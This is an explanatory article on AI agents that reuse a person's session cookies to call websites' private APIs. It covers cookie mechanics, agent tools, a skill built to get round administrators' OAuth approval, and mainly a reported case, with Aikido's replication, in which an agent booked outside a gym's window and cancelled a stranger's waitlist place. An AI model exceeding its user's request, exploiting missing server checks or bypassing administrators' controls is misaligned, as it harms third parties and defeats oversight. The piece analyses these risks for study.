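# AI agents that use a person's logged-in session to call private application APIs

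## How a logged-in session works and what an agent inherits from it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by choosing and taking actions itself. People give agents errands on websites where they hold accounts, such as booking a class or downloading old invoices. Some websites provide an application programming interface (API) for outside software, which is a set of addresses where a program can send requests and get back data instead of a web page. Many sites have no such API, or have one that doesn't cover the errand. But the site's own pages use similar addresses to fetch data and carry out the user's clicks, and an agent that can use the user's login can send requests to them too. The company hasn't documented these addresses or offered them to outsiders, but the agent's requests work because they look to the server like the account holder's own.

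It is harder to say whether anyone has permitted this, and the answer depends on how websites recognise their users.

### The session cookie

HTTP, the basic protocol of the web, does not connect one request to the next, so a site needs its own way to link a request to open an inbox with the login a minute earlier. MDN's *Session management*, a page in Mozilla's reference for web developers, describes the usual method. When the user logs in, the server creates a record of the session and sends the browser an identifier for it. The browser stores the identifier and returns it with every later request. The server then looks up the record and uses it to decide what the request is allowed to do.

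The identifier usually travels in a cookie, a short piece of text that a server gives a browser to keep and send back. Bingler, West and Wilander (2026), in *Cookies*, the latest revision of the cookie standard, give the example of a cookie named SID with the value 31d4d96e407aad42. Those sixteen characters contain no name, no password and no list of rights. They work like a cloakroom ticket: the coat is on the server. A cookie that does this job is a session cookie, and on many sites it makes the whole difference between a logged-in user and a stranger. (Some sites keep the session record itself in the browser, with the server's digital signature on it. That makes a session harder to cancel early, but for an agent the effect is the same.)

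The browser automatically attaches a site's cookie to requests to that site, whatever caused them, subject to the cookie's settings. Those settings limit which sites receive the cookie, so a bank's cookie does not go to a newspaper. Bingler and colleagues call this automatic attachment ambient authority and list it among the weaknesses of cookies. The address in a request identifies what to act on, the cookie supplies the authority to act, and the two can come from different parties. In the best-known abuse, cross-site request forgery, a hostile page causes a visitor's browser to send a request to, say, the visitor's bank. The browser attaches the bank's cookie, although the hostile page never had a copy. Sites have defences against this attack. An agent in the user's browser relies on the same separation for a legitimate purpose, composing the request while the browser adds the authority.

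A session cookie is normally a bearer credential, meaning a secret that works for whoever holds it, with no proof of who that is. The volume on bearer tokens in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use "in any way that any other party in possession of it can". That definition was written for a different kind of token, but NIST's *Session Management*, part of the US standards institute's guidelines on digital identity, applies the same word to the secrets that keep a browser session going. Even if a site encrypts and signs the contents of its cookies, a copy will still work from another browser, as Bingler and colleagues point out. Device-bound cookies, a newer technique, are different because they require proof that the request comes from the machine where the user logged in.

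A login may be much stronger than the cookie it creates. A user might enter a password and then a code from a phone, but after that the cookie alone is enough for hours or weeks. Under NIST guidelines, a session can inherit the assurance level of the login that started it, but never a higher one. Anyone who uses the cookie therefore gets the benefit of the second factor without having to pass it. This is why NIST's *B.6 Session Management*, written for an earlier edition of the guidelines, rates session hijacking as no less damaging than a failure of the login itself.

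A session cookie usually lets an agent do everything the account can do. The server's record identifies a user but not normally a task, so the user cannot hand over a session that allows reading messages but not deleting them. Sites can limit a session by requiring a fresh login before a risky step, such as changing the password (MDN's example), or by ending it after a period of inactivity or after a fixed time regardless of activity. MDN defines inactivity as a period in which the browser or other client sends no requests, so an agent that works overnight keeps the session open while its user sleeps, and only the fixed time limit is sure to make the user log in again.

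### Authentication, authorisation and two kinds of API

Security engineers distinguish authentication from authorisation. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes advice on web security, defines authentication in its *Authentication Cheat Sheet* as verifying that a person, organisation or website is who or what it claims to be. Authorisation concerns what that party may then do. The error codes that Jones and Hardt specify reflect this distinction. A server should return 401 if a token has expired or is otherwise invalid, and 403 if the token is valid but the request needs more privileges than it provides.

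A session cookie authenticates a request by identifying the account, but it does not establish that the account holder is at the keyboard or knows about the request. The service must still authorise each request through server-side checks, which are rules the server enforces whatever the web page shows. Hiding the Delete button from ordinary members does not prevent them from deleting anything unless the server also refuses their delete requests. People who use only the page never find out which rules the server enforces and which exist only in the layout, but a program that sends requests directly can find out by accident.

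An official API is an interface that a service documents and offers to outside software, usually with its own keys and limits. Many of these interfaces use OAuth, a standard for letting one program act for a user at another service. The standard's main document, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), lists the problems with the practice OAuth was meant to replace, in which users gave outside programs their passwords. The outside program has to store the password. It gets far more access than it needs, and the user cannot limit that access to part of the account or to a period of time. The user can cut off one program only by changing the password, which cuts off all of them.

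OAuth replaces the password with an access token, which has a lifetime and a scope, the list of things the token may be used for. In Hardt's example, a printing service needs someone's photos. The user logs in with a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request, and that server issues the printing service a token for the stored photos. The printing service never handles the password. It deals with the photo site under its own name, so the site can tell whose program is calling. NIST also forbids services to treat an access token alone as a sign that the user is present, so the site has no reason to mistake the program for the person.

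A private API is the set of undocumented endpoints (addresses that accept requests) that a service's own web pages or apps call. It is private in the sense that the company has not offered the endpoints to anyone else, has issued no keys for them, and may change them without notice. The endpoints are not secret, since every browser that loads the page calls them. They typically accept the user's session as the credential. Most of Hardt's complaints about shared passwords also apply to sessions. An agent with a session gets the whole account for as long as the session lasts, and the user can seldom cut off the agent without logging out as well. A session is still better than a password because it expires and using it does not reveal the password.

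### Two ways to make the call

An agent can call a private API with its user's session in two ways. In an in-page call, the agent sends the request from inside the logged-in browser, which attaches the session cookie automatically. In a copied-cookie call, another program sends the request with a session cookie copied from the browser.

An agent that calls a private API from inside the page doesn't need to see the session cookie. MDN warns that hostile code running in a page may be unable to read the cookie but can still send requests from the user's browser, and the server will grant those requests the user's privileges. An agent that the user has invited in has the same access. The cookie stays in the browser, and the agent's access normally ends when the user closes the browser or logs out.

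A copied-cookie call works because the cookie is a bearer credential. Copying it also leaves the secret in two places, one of which may be a computer the user does not control. The copy keeps working after the user closes the laptop, until the server ends the session. But the service has a better chance of detecting a copied cookie than an in-page call. MDN lists a new network address or device among the signs of a possibly stolen session, and a copied cookie may well be used from one. An in-page call on the user's own machine comes from the same browser and address as the user's clicks.

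Browsers have two protections against code from other parties, but they do not necessarily stop an agent acting for the user. MDN's *Same-origin policy* defines the first as a restriction on how a document or script from one origin (roughly, one website) can interact with resources from another. It prevents a page of recipes from reading the webmail open in the next tab. The second, HttpOnly, is a cookie setting that keeps scripts in the page from reading the cookie, so hostile code cannot send the session identifier to its author. If an agent works within the site's own page, its requests have the same origin as the site's, so the policy allows them, and the agent does not need to read an HttpOnly cookie because the browser attaches it. If the agent works through software that the user has given access to the browser's stored data, the rules for web pages do not apply to it. Neither protection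 has failed in these cases, because their designers meant them to separate one website from another, not to check whether the user or the user's software is acting.

Which sessions an agent inherits depends on the product. Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) examined eight agents that operate web browsers in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome was an extension to the user's existing browser, and Perplexity's Comet was a complete browser meant to replace it, so either could be logged in wherever its user was. Browser Use, an open-source tool, opened the user's copy of Chrome with a separate profile that lacked the user's history and passwords, and presumably the logins too. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent ran a browser in the cloud, where the user would have to log in again.

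An agent may not need to log in again for every task, though. Ukani and colleagues sent each of eight agents to a test page that stored a cookie and some other data, then started a new task and checked what remained. Four kept at least some of this data by default. ChatGPT Agent kept only cookies, which can preserve a login from one task to the next.

### The four permissions

When an agent sends a request to a private API with its user's session, people can mean four different things by saying that it was allowed:

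1. what the user asked for;
2. what the account is entitled to do under the service's rules for accounts of that kind;
3. what the service's terms allow, including any terms about automated access;
4. what the server's checks let through.

The user gives the permission to run the errand. The service gives the other three in different forms and often through different people, since the staff who write the terms rarely write the server's checks. Only those checks run automatically when a request arrives.

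A server may accept requests that the service's rules forbid. Suppose Ines has borrowed an atlas and a novel from a city library whose website has no official API. When a borrower presses Renew, the page sends the loan number to a private endpoint. The library lets borrowers renew a loan once, unless another reader has reserved the book. Its terms let borrowers use software to manage their own loans, but not to get around the lending rules. When a renewal request arrives, the server checks only that the session is valid and that the loan belongs to the account. It does not check for reservations. The page does that, and greys out the Renew button if another reader has reserved the book.

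Ines asks her agent to renew the atlas, which nobody else wants and which she has not renewed before. The agent makes an in-page call with that loan's number. The renewal meets all four conditions: Ines asked for it, a borrower is entitled to it, the terms allow software to do it, and the server finds a valid session and the right account.

The agent then comes across the novel, due back the same day, and renews that too, although another reader has reserved it. Ines did not ask for this renewal, no borrower is entitled to renew a reserved book, and the terms forbid using software to do so. The server checks only that the session is valid and that the loan belongs to Ines, so it moves the due date, and the other reader has to wait three more weeks. The two renewal requests differ only in the loan number, and the library's log records both as successful renewals by Ines.

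Small changes to the story change what goes wrong. If Ines had said "renew everything", the agent would have followed her instructions by renewing the novel, but her account still wouldn't have been entitled to the renewal, because she had no right to override the reservation. If the terms banned automated requests, renewing the atlas would break them too, even though Ines, the lending rule and the server would all have allowed it and the request would be identical. An outsider can also cause a failure through prompt injection, which is text placed in content an agent reads that makes it follow someone other than its user. For example, a sentence planted in a book review might get the agent to cancel a reservation that Ines had made and wanted to keep. The server would accept the request because her account is allowed to cancel its own reservations.

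The library can fix part of this. If it moves the reservation rule from the page to the server, the server will refuse the request to renew the novel. The library could also try to enforce its terms by blocking traffic that looks automated, though an in-page call from Ines's own browser shows few signs of automation. It can't enforce Ines's instruction as long as the agent uses her session, because she gave the instruction to the agent and the request that reached the library contained only a cookie and a loan number.

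## Agent tools built to find and call private APIs

Ines and her library are invented, but several real products also find the endpoints behind a website and call them with the user's login. One is Craft Agents, an open-source application where people give an agent tasks by chat. In its built-in browser, the user can log in to websites and the agent can click, type and run scripts. Craft's *API Discovery*, a page of the documentation, describes a technique that the company says is often a hundred times faster than clicking.

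The agent first clicks through one item so that the page sends its usual requests, then looks for requests that returned structured data. In Craft's example, one of them goes to the path /api/v1/employees/132/time-off. The agent recognises that 132 identifies an employee and that a different number would bring up a different employee. It tests the request once from a script running in the page. If the test works, it sends requests for all employees in parallel and puts the results in a table. The agent needs no key or password because the requests are made from within the page.

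Craft tells its users that they don't need to ask explicitly for direct API calls. An agent that notices it is clicking through many similar items will often switch to them by itself. Craft doesn't mention notifying the user when this happens, so someone who asked for clicking may get direct calls instead and find out only from the speed.

The product's permission settings don't take into account whether a service has offered an endpoint to outsiders. Craft's *Permissions* describes three modes: Explore lets the agent read but blocks changes, Ask to Edit (the default) prompts the user before anything riskier than reading, and Execute runs everything without asking. The modes sort operations by the damage they could do, so a request for somebody's sick-leave record counts as an ordinary read because it changes nothing.

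### Sick leave for 25 employees

In Craft's own example, a user asks the agent to go to the company's HR portal, click through all the employees and make a spreadsheet of their sick-leave days over the last 12 months. Clicking takes 5 to 10 seconds for each of the 25 employees, while a direct call takes about 100 milliseconds. At 10 seconds each, clicking takes a little over four minutes in total. Craft says the direct calls take about two seconds in total because they run in parallel. That is roughly 120 times faster, or 60 times if clicking takes 5 seconds per employee. Craft does not explain how it measured these times, and the two seconds appear to leave out the first employee, whom the agent has to click through to find the endpoint.

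Tham, Garcia and Hahn (2026), in *Internal APIs Are All You Need*, measured a much smaller gain. Tham works for Unbrowse AI, which makes such a tool, so these figures also come from a vendor, though with a published method. On 94 websites, calling an endpoint the tool already knew took 950 milliseconds on average, 3.6 times faster than the 3,404 milliseconds an automated browser took to load the page and read the same facts. The browser followed a fixed script and looked up one thing at a time, with no language model working out where to click next, which probably explains much of the difference from Craft's figure. Finding the endpoint on an unfamiliar site took 12.4 seconds on average, so the tool usually needed three to five uses to make up for the search. Direct calls are therefore most useful for long lists and repeated jobs, and save little or no time on a single lookup.

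The four permissions differ in the HR example, even though nothing goes wrong. The user asked for sick-leave days over 12 months. The agent returned separate columns for 2025 and 2026 to date, along with each person's department and job title, which Craft calls a bonus. The user may welcome the extra columns, or she may forward the spreadsheet without noticing that it contains more about her colleagues than she meant to share.

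Craft doesn't mention her job, which determines what her account is entitled to see. An HR manager can presumably read everyone's sick leave, and a team leader perhaps only the team's. The portal's pages would show the team leader links to her own team, but an agent that fills in employee numbers can request anyone's record. A well-built server refuses requests for records she isn't entitled to see, but one that checks only for a valid session returns them. Security engineers call this flaw broken object level authorisation, meaning that the server does not check whether the user may act on the particular record named in the request. An agent can run into the flaw without looking for it, by trying employee numbers in sequence.

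Craft's page covers logins, rate limits and browser restrictions, but not the service's terms. If the portal's terms forbid automated access, they probably forbid an agent from clicking through the portal as well as calling its API. According to Craft, all 25 requests passed the server's checks.

Clicking through pages and calling the API reach the same records under the same login, so the case for treating them differently rests on what the page does along the way. A clicking agent opens one employee every few seconds, while a calling agent sends 25 requests at once. For hundreds of items, Craft's agent sends batches of 20 to 50 with short delays to avoid overwhelming the server or hitting its rate limits. A page may also show a notice that last month's figures are provisional, or ask the user for a reason before opening a medical record. An agent that clicks on the first employee and calls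 the API for the rest may see a notice on the first page, but it will miss one that appears only on the seventeenth.

### Limits that exist only on the screen

Fabric Agents, another application with a built-in browser, has a similar feature. In the example in its *API discovery*, the user tells the agent to open an admin panel, find the API that loads the list of users and fetch the top 100. The page requests 20 users at a time, so the agent finds that request in the browser's log, changes the 20 to 100 and sends it again. According to Fabric Agents, an API will often return 100 or even 500 records when the page loads only 20.

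The limit of 20 records may be just what fits on a screen, or it may be the owner's way of making it tedious to copy the whole user list. The agent can't tell which from the request. An owner who cares about the limit should enforce it on the server, but the server returning 100 records doesn't show that anyone decided to allow it.

Skipping the page matters more when a request changes something, as in another Fabric Agents example, which creates an entry in an issue tracker. When a web page shows an "Are you sure?" box, the browser doesn't send the request until the user clicks OK. An agent that sends the request directly skips the box and any warning in it about who else the change will affect. That can hurt people other than the user, as when an agent booking a gym class removed another member from the waitlist.

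Fabric's log creates a smaller problem of the same kind. It records each request's address, method and status code, but omits the headers because they contain credentials and the contents because they can be large. To see what a request returned, the agent has to send it again, which is harmless for a read but would create a second issue if the original request had created one.

The feature can also use any logins left from earlier sessions, because Fabric Agents' browser keeps its cookies even when the application restarts. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, is more cautious by default. It opens a temporary browser profile for each session, so it starts without any logins.

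### When the cookie leaves the browser

Craft Agents and Fabric Agents keep the session cookie in the browser. Other tools extract it or test whether a service would accept it outside the browser.

skills.sh's *SaaS Session Recon* is a test of this sort from the software company Inkeep. It is a skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job, and skills.sh is a public directory of such files. The skill directs an agent to find out whether a business service such as Slack or Salesforce accepts requests with a session cookie in place of an official credential. Inkeep gives its reason openly. Many companies require an IT administrator to approve an outside application before it can connect through OAuth, and a session cookie needs no approval, so a browser extension could serve as an "invisible API proxy".

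The agent compares calls from inside the browser with calls from a separate program. If both work, anyone with a copy of the cookie could probably use the account. If only the browser's calls work, the service may have tied the session to that browser. The agent also checks whether the cookie gives more access than the approved route, by allowing operations for which an official application would need a broader scope.

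Inkeep's safety rules require the agent to try reading before writing, ask the user before changing anything, delete only what it created, and record at most the first ten characters of a cookie. These rules protect the user's data and secrets but do nothing for the administrator, whose approval the tool is designed to avoid needing. A work account partly belongs to the employer, so the employee's consent does not settle which software may connect to it.

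Unbrowse, the tool that Tham and colleagues describe, also makes its calls outside the browser. It learns endpoints from the traffic of agents that use it and publishes them in a shared index, which by early 2026 covered more than 500 sites. Credentials stay encrypted on each user's computer. If a site is in the index, an agent can call its endpoints with its own user's credentials without opening the page, so it can't see even the first warning. A malicious contributor could also publish an endpoint that collects other people's data, and Tham and colleagues admit that their checks might miss it.

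agentcookie goes furthest. Its documentation, pkg.go.dev's *agentcookie* (2026), addresses people whose agent runs on a second Mac: "It needs to act as you on every site you're already logged into." The program watches the cookies in the user's everyday browser and sends each change to the second machine within moments, along with API keys and other tokens, while nobody is at either keyboard. By default it sends the cookies for every site, although the user can restrict it to a list. It encrypts them on the way. On arrival it leaves an unencrypted copy on the second Mac, and the option to encrypt stored copies is off by default. Anthropic offers a narrower kind of copying for the browser built into its Claude desktop application. The user confirms an import of cookies and can choose the sites, though every site starts out selected.

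With an in-page call, an attacker has to influence the agent or the browser while the session is open. Once agentcookie has copied the user's cookies, an attacker who can read one file on the second Mac gets access to a large share of the user's online accounts, including those on sites the agent never needed. To disable the copies, the user would have to end each session at the site that issued it. Copies of device-bound cookies stop working on their own within minutes, but in May 2026 Google was the only broad adopter.

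If the agent has to write the copied cookie into a command, the cookie also passes through the language model and may remain in a transcript or log. An in-page call avoids this.

### How automated audits judged these skills

Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* announced that three security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, were auditing the more than 60,000 skills then in the skills.sh directory. Users can see the results on each skill's page and again before installation.

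Gen Agent Trust Hub's *private-api-reversal* (2026) audits a skill that teaches an agent to reproduce a web application's private requests in a separate program. Gen passed the skill with the rating "safe", but in the same report labeled its treatment of credentials unsafe because the skill contains detailed instructions and code for extracting and reusing session cookies.

Snyk's *browser-cdp* (2026) failed a different skill, rated "critical", that copies the user's Chrome profile, including logins, into a browser that an agent can control. Snyk considered this a malicious code pattern even though it found no code that sent the data anywhere. Socket's *browser-cdp* (2026), from the same morning, only warned about the skill and described its code as not overtly malicious.

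Gen's pass for private-api-reversal and Snyk's "critical" rating for browser-cdp don't contradict each other, since the two do different things. However, Snyk's *private-api-reversal* (2026), time-stamped the same minute as Gen's audit, fails that skill as high risk. Snyk failed it for the same handling of cookies that Gen had only remarked on.

Inkeep's skill did worse. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *saas-session-recon* (2026) failed it as high risk, objecting first that it is designed to bypass a company's security governance. Snyk's *saas-session-recon* (2026) rated it critical. Socket's *saas-session-recon* (2026) gave it only a warning, finding its purpose plausible for security testing but the risk significant without "explicit authorization". An auditor can't tell from the skill's instructions whether the person installing it has that authorisation. The user could be a member of the company's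 security team or an employee whose request the IT department turned down.

### The case for calling private APIs

Defenders of the practice point out that the user could do all of this by hand. skills.sh's *Private API Reversal*, the skill that Gen and Snyk disagreed about, presents itself as replacing a person's clicks with a program, without exploiting vulnerabilities or reaching data the user has no permission to access. This argument is persuasive for someone downloading her own invoices, but weaker for the HR portal, where the data belongs to 25 other people and the user's right to look up one of them may not include a right to compile data on all of them.

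A private API may also be the only way to connect a program to an application. Tham and colleagues point out that most websites lack a public API, and the documentation for existing ones can be incomplete. *APISENSOR* (2026) reports that in Dify, an actively maintained open-source project, undocumented endpoints handle core functions of the console, so a developer who trusted the official reference could conclude that those functions didn't exist. An endpoint may be undocumented only because nobody got round to documenting it or because the company decided against outside access, and it looks the same in both cases.

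Both products advise using an official connection where there is one. But Craft's *Browser* also recommends the browser "when source setup is blocked and you need results now" (a "source" is a configured connection to a service). That advice makes sense if a technical fault has blocked the connection, but if an administrator has blocked it, the agent is working around the administrator's refusal.

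Accessibility is a good reason to call private APIs, though the makers of these tools don't give it. A person who can't use a mouse, or whose screen reader can't interpret a badly built page, may be able to complete a task only if software calls the endpoint directly. An agent that clicks through the page can also help, but it may fail on the same bad page. An agent that calls the API should give this user the warnings and confirmations the page would have shown, since she is the least able to check for herself.

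Speed is easier to defend, at least for long lists, but it takes away the user's chance to interrupt. A user watching an agent click through 25 employees can stop it at the third, but has no time to stop a batch of requests that finishes in two seconds. If those requests make changes, the user may have 25 mistakes to undo.

### The case against it

The developers of a private endpoint may have relied on their own page to enforce a rule, as the library did with reserved books, and a direct call bypasses that check. Developers are usually told, rightly, to enforce such rules on the server, because an attacker could send the same request. That advice doesn't help the reader waiting for the novel, and agents make such failures more likely because they send these requests for ordinary users who mean no harm.

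Sites may also object to the load. Tham and colleagues argue that programmatic requests typically take fewer resources to serve than full pages. This is plausible when one request replaces one page, but the saving shrinks if the agent requests 500 records just because the API allows it. Unbrowse also has each installation test known endpoints every six hours, so sites receive requests that aren't part of any user's task. Tham and colleagues concede that sites which haven't opted in are a "grey area", and their tool did not yet check robots.txt, the file in which a site lists addresses that automated visitors should avoid. The load can affect the user too, since Fabric Agents warns that the agent's requests count towards the user's normal quota.

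Craft lists "stable API contracts" among the advantages of direct calls, although the owner of a private API hasn't promised to keep it stable. Craft is partly right, because a redesign often moves buttons without changing the endpoints behind them, and an agent that rediscovers the endpoint for each task will pick up most changes. A saved program is more vulnerable to changes in the API. skills.sh's guide to private APIs warns that such programs break silently, and that a renamed field can produce a wrong result instead of an error. For example, a spreadsheet could wrongly show zeros in the sick-leave column and still look complete.

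The lack of scope is a harder objection to answer, but it applies to any agent that borrows a login, including one that clicks through the interface. The tools can add their own limits, such as Craft's Explore mode or agentcookie's list of permitted sites, and these help against mistakes. But the limits run on the user's side and are invisible to the service. The user can switch them off, and an attacker who has the cookie can ignore them.

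The service also has no separate log of what the agent did, though the agent's software could keep one. Fabric Agents keeps a log, but only of the last 500 requests, in memory and without their contents, which is a reasonable way to protect credentials. If a user finds a month later that someone changed 40 records under her name, that log will be gone, and the service will have recorded the changes as hers.

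## The agent that booked a gym class and removed another member from the waitlist

In April 2026 Andrew Bird, who lives in Melbourne and works in AI, asked an agent to book him into a gym class. The agent found a way to book classes before the gym opened bookings. When he asked about a waitlist, it removed another member from the list. ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster, reported the case in August as the country's first known autonomous cyberattack.

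The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that takes instructions through a chat app such as WhatsApp. Bird ran it on Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. He had already used it to manage his email and calendar and to book restaurants, according to the BBC's report, republished as Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*. The popular classes filled up fast and he was tired of refreshing the page, as Bird wrote in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, a post on the website of the AI company Affinda. (Mythos is a later Anthropic model, which the company had just announced.)

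Within minutes of getting the task, the agent told Bird that it could book him in much further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird was fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, and he asked whether it could move him to the top. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agent's answer, published by ABC, that the booking system's API had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations". The agent had tested this on the person in first place, and the cancellation had gone through.

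The removal moved Bird from fourth to third on the waitlist. Removing any one of the three people ahead of him would have had the same effect, and the agent would have had to remove all three to put him first.

Bird asked the agent to undo the cancellation. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the agent replied that it could not restore the person, who would have to rejoin the waitlist. Bird then told it to email the company that made the booking software. He said the email explained the vulnerability, suggested fixes and compared the operations that lacked a check with those that had one. He added that the agent wrote it only because he told it to.

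Neither Bird nor any of the reporters explains how the agent was logged in. Bird wrote only that he had let it act on his behalf inside a real system. Since it was making bookings in his name, it presumably had one of his credentials, which could have been a logged-in browser session, a copied cookie, his password or a token from the gym's app. They also don't say whether the vendor had documented the API for outsiders, so it may not have been private in the strict sense. This hardly matters for the cancellation, because a server that doesn't check who owns a reservation will accept the request whichever of these credentials the agent used.

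### A limit in the page and a missing check on the server

The agent used two flaws with different causes. The first concerned the booking window, the period before a class when members may reserve a place. Reporters described what the agent could do but not why the server allowed it. Several readers of Slashdot's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Website In First Known Australian Autonomous Cyber Attack* guessed that only the web page enforced the limit, with the date picker offering the permitted dates while the server accepted any date it received. One could imagine the developer deciding to restrict the date picker and keep the API flexible. If the guess is right, the vendor made the same mistake the library made with reserved books.

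The second flaw was broken object level authorisation, which in the HR example could have exposed colleagues' sick leave. Here the server didn't check whose reservation it was cancelling, which let a gym member delete a stranger's place on the waitlist. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) notes that OWASP, which put the flaw first in its 2023 list of API security risks, recommends an ownership check on every endpoint that receives a record's identifier and acts on the record.

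Checking permissions on every endpoint is hard. According to Bird, the vendor used GraphQL, a type of API in which a program names the operation it wants. An operation that changes data is called a mutation. Developers often write the permission check for each mutation separately, so they can get it right in one and forget it in the next. *This is going to hurt part 4 security at machine speed*, a blog post by the software company Conduction, describes the gym's system as having proper checks on creating a booking and joining a list but none on cancelling.

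That would explain why the agent couldn't undo the removal. Bird's account could cancel anyone's place on a waitlist, but an authorisation check on additions let it add only Bird. *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, from the Australian Computer Society's magazine, reports that the agent gave a similar explanation, referring to various API calls and their authorisation. Even without the check on additions, the removed member would probably have rejoined at the back of the waitlist.

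The agent also needed to identify the reservation to cancel. A page that shows a member's place on a waitlist may well download the entire list to count the position, which would have sent the identifiers of the other reservations to Bird's browser every time he looked. A commenter on Schneier's blog doubted the story because the gym must have exposed its whole waitlist, but a page that worked this way would have done so.

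The two flaws also differ in whom they hurt. Booking months ahead is unfair to everyone who waits for the window to open, but no particular person loses anything they had, and the member can give the place back. The cancellation took a waitlist place from one identifiable person, and Bird couldn't restore it.

### What Bird asked for and what the server accepted

The agent had a different mix of the four permissions for each thing it did or tried to do. No one has reported the gym's or the vendor's terms, so that column is partly guesswork.

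| Action | Did Bird ask for it? | Was his account entitled to it? | Did the terms allow it? | Did the server accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book a class inside the normal window | Yes | Yes | Unknown, if they cover automated booking | Yes |
| Book weeks or months ahead | No, he asked for a class | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Cancel the first person's place | No, he asked whether he could move up | No | Almost certainly not | Yes |
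| Put that person back | Yes | Probably not | Unknown | No |

The second row depends on a detail that the accounts disagree about. Bird wrote that the agent *could* book classes months early, and according to Tom's Hardware it offered him the option. The BBC and others report that it actually made the bookings. An offer would have left the decision with Bird. If the agent went ahead and booked, it decided for him that he wanted to break the gym's rule, and he learned of it afterwards. (The accounts also vary between weeks and months. One of Schneier's commenters noticed that ABC's own article used both.)

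The waitlist request is harder to judge because Bird asked whether something was possible. The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) stresses that he never told the agent to remove anyone. Some Slashdot readers were less forgiving. They argued that a waitlist has a fixed order, so anyone who asks to move up is asking to get ahead of other people. Others compared Bird's request to phoning the gym and asking the receptionist, "is there anything you can do?" The caller means no harm and relies on the receptionist to know what she isn't allowed to do.

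The comparison with the receptionist seems fairer to Bird. There can be innocent ways to move up a list, such as paying for priority or switching to a session that still has room. A sensible assistant would have looked for those and then told him there were none. Still, his question gave the agent a goal that, without such an option, it could reach only at someone else's expense, and he might have noticed that.

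The agent described the cancellation as a test. It later apologised and told Bird it should have used a dry run instead of a live call, according to The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*. But a dry run that sends nothing can't show whether the server would refuse the cancellation. To find out safely, the agent would have needed a second account belonging to someone who had agreed to lose their place. Without one, it could have stopped and told Bird that it knew of no permitted way to move him up the waitlist.

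A few readers concluded that the agent had done nothing wrong because the server accepted the request. One argued that APIs exist so that programs can talk to each other, and that developers are responsible if their server accepts nonsense calls. Another answered that walking into a house past a "keep out" sign is a crime in most places even if the door is unlocked. The first argument has some force for the booking window, which might have been only a matter of layout, like the 20-user limit in Fabric Agents' example. It has very little force for the cancellation, because no gym wants its members to delete each other's places, and the agent itself noted in its message that the check was missing.

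### Reasons to doubt the story

Nearly everything known about the case comes from Bird's post in April and his interview with ABC in August, in which he gave only his first name. In the post, he wrote that the agent could cancel other members' reservations and remove them from the waitlist, but he didn't say it had done so to anyone. The stranger in first place, the move from fourth to third and the failed undo all come from ABC's report.

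Bird has since deleted the post without explaining why, and he declined a BBC interview. Readers who found an archived copy thought a language model had written it, and one reported that an AI-text detector had also flagged it. Bird works for a company that sells AI products, and commenters on Schneier's blog pointed out that such a company gains from stories about powerful agents. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* remarks that some stories of this type feel like marketing stunts.

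None of this shows that Bird made the story up. Someone who works with language models all day might well use one to draft a true account. A person seeking publicity would probably not have withheld his surname, deleted the post and turned down the BBC. Someone worried about having broken the law might do all three, though Bird hasn't given that as his reason. The missing details are a better reason for caution, because the cancellation is the most serious part of the story and the post doesn't describe it.

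The part of the chat that ABC published is stronger evidence of what the agent told Bird than of what happened on the server, because agents sometimes report successes that didn't occur. The vendor could settle the question from its logs, but it told reporters that it doesn't discuss specific security matters, according to Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class*. Anthropic declined to comment. The removed member hasn't come forward and may never have known, because a cancelled waitlist place looks like a glitch to the person who loses it.

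*Incident 1642* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the event to 30 April and uses the word "reportedly". Its two sources are Bird's post and ABC's article, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Ten runs in an imitation gym

The security company Aikido tested whether an agent would behave as Bird described. It built a synthetic gym booking application with both reported flaws. The page let members book only one week ahead, but the server didn't apply that limit to direct requests, and the function for cancelling a reservation didn't check whether the logged-in user owned it. Aikido connected an April build of OpenClaw running Claude Opus 4.6, so that the software would resemble Bird's, and held ten conversations with it, totalling 1,130 messages and tool calls. According to TechRepublic, the researchers never explicitly told the model to exploit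 a vulnerability.

The agent got around the booking limit in nine of the ten runs. In five of those, it did so in response to the user's first message, without being pressed. In two runs, it cancelled another (synthetic) user's reservation.

Ten runs give only a rough idea of the underlying rates. The standard 95% confidence intervals run from about 55% to almost 100% for the booking limit, and from about 3% to 56% for the cancellation. The difference between nine and two is still probably real, but the totals don't explain it. The model may be more reluctant to harm a person it can identify than to ignore a date limit, or cancelling someone's place may take more steps and offer fewer chances to try.

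Aikido tested one build of OpenClaw with one application and warned against generalising to Claude or to agents in general. It also ran the model without thinking tokens, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, and expected more reasoning to lead to more refusals. If Bird's agent ran with thinking on, Aikido's rates may be too high for his case.

The company also sells security and already had a firm view of OpenClaw. Durnas's earlier article for Aikido, *Why Trying to Secure OpenClaw is Ridiculous*, is a guide to running the program safely that opens by advising readers not to use it. That may have influenced the decision to run the experiment, but it doesn't change the counts.

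In Aikido's experiment, with this model and these flaws, the agent sometimes did what Bird described without being told to, which answers the objection that an agent never would. The results can't confirm that the real booking system had the flaws, because Aikido took them from the reports and built them into its test. They also can't show that a member of Bird's gym lost a place.

Aikido's results also suggest that Bird's case, if true, wasn't typical. Eight of its ten agents did not cancel anyone else's place, and a user whose agent only booked a class early might not blog about it. Schneier concluded from the incident that AI will find and exploit any vulnerability. Aikido's result for the booking limit comes close to supporting that claim, but its result for cancellations falls well short. Still, a flaw that one in five agents will exploit is a serious problem for a service that thousands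 of agents visit.

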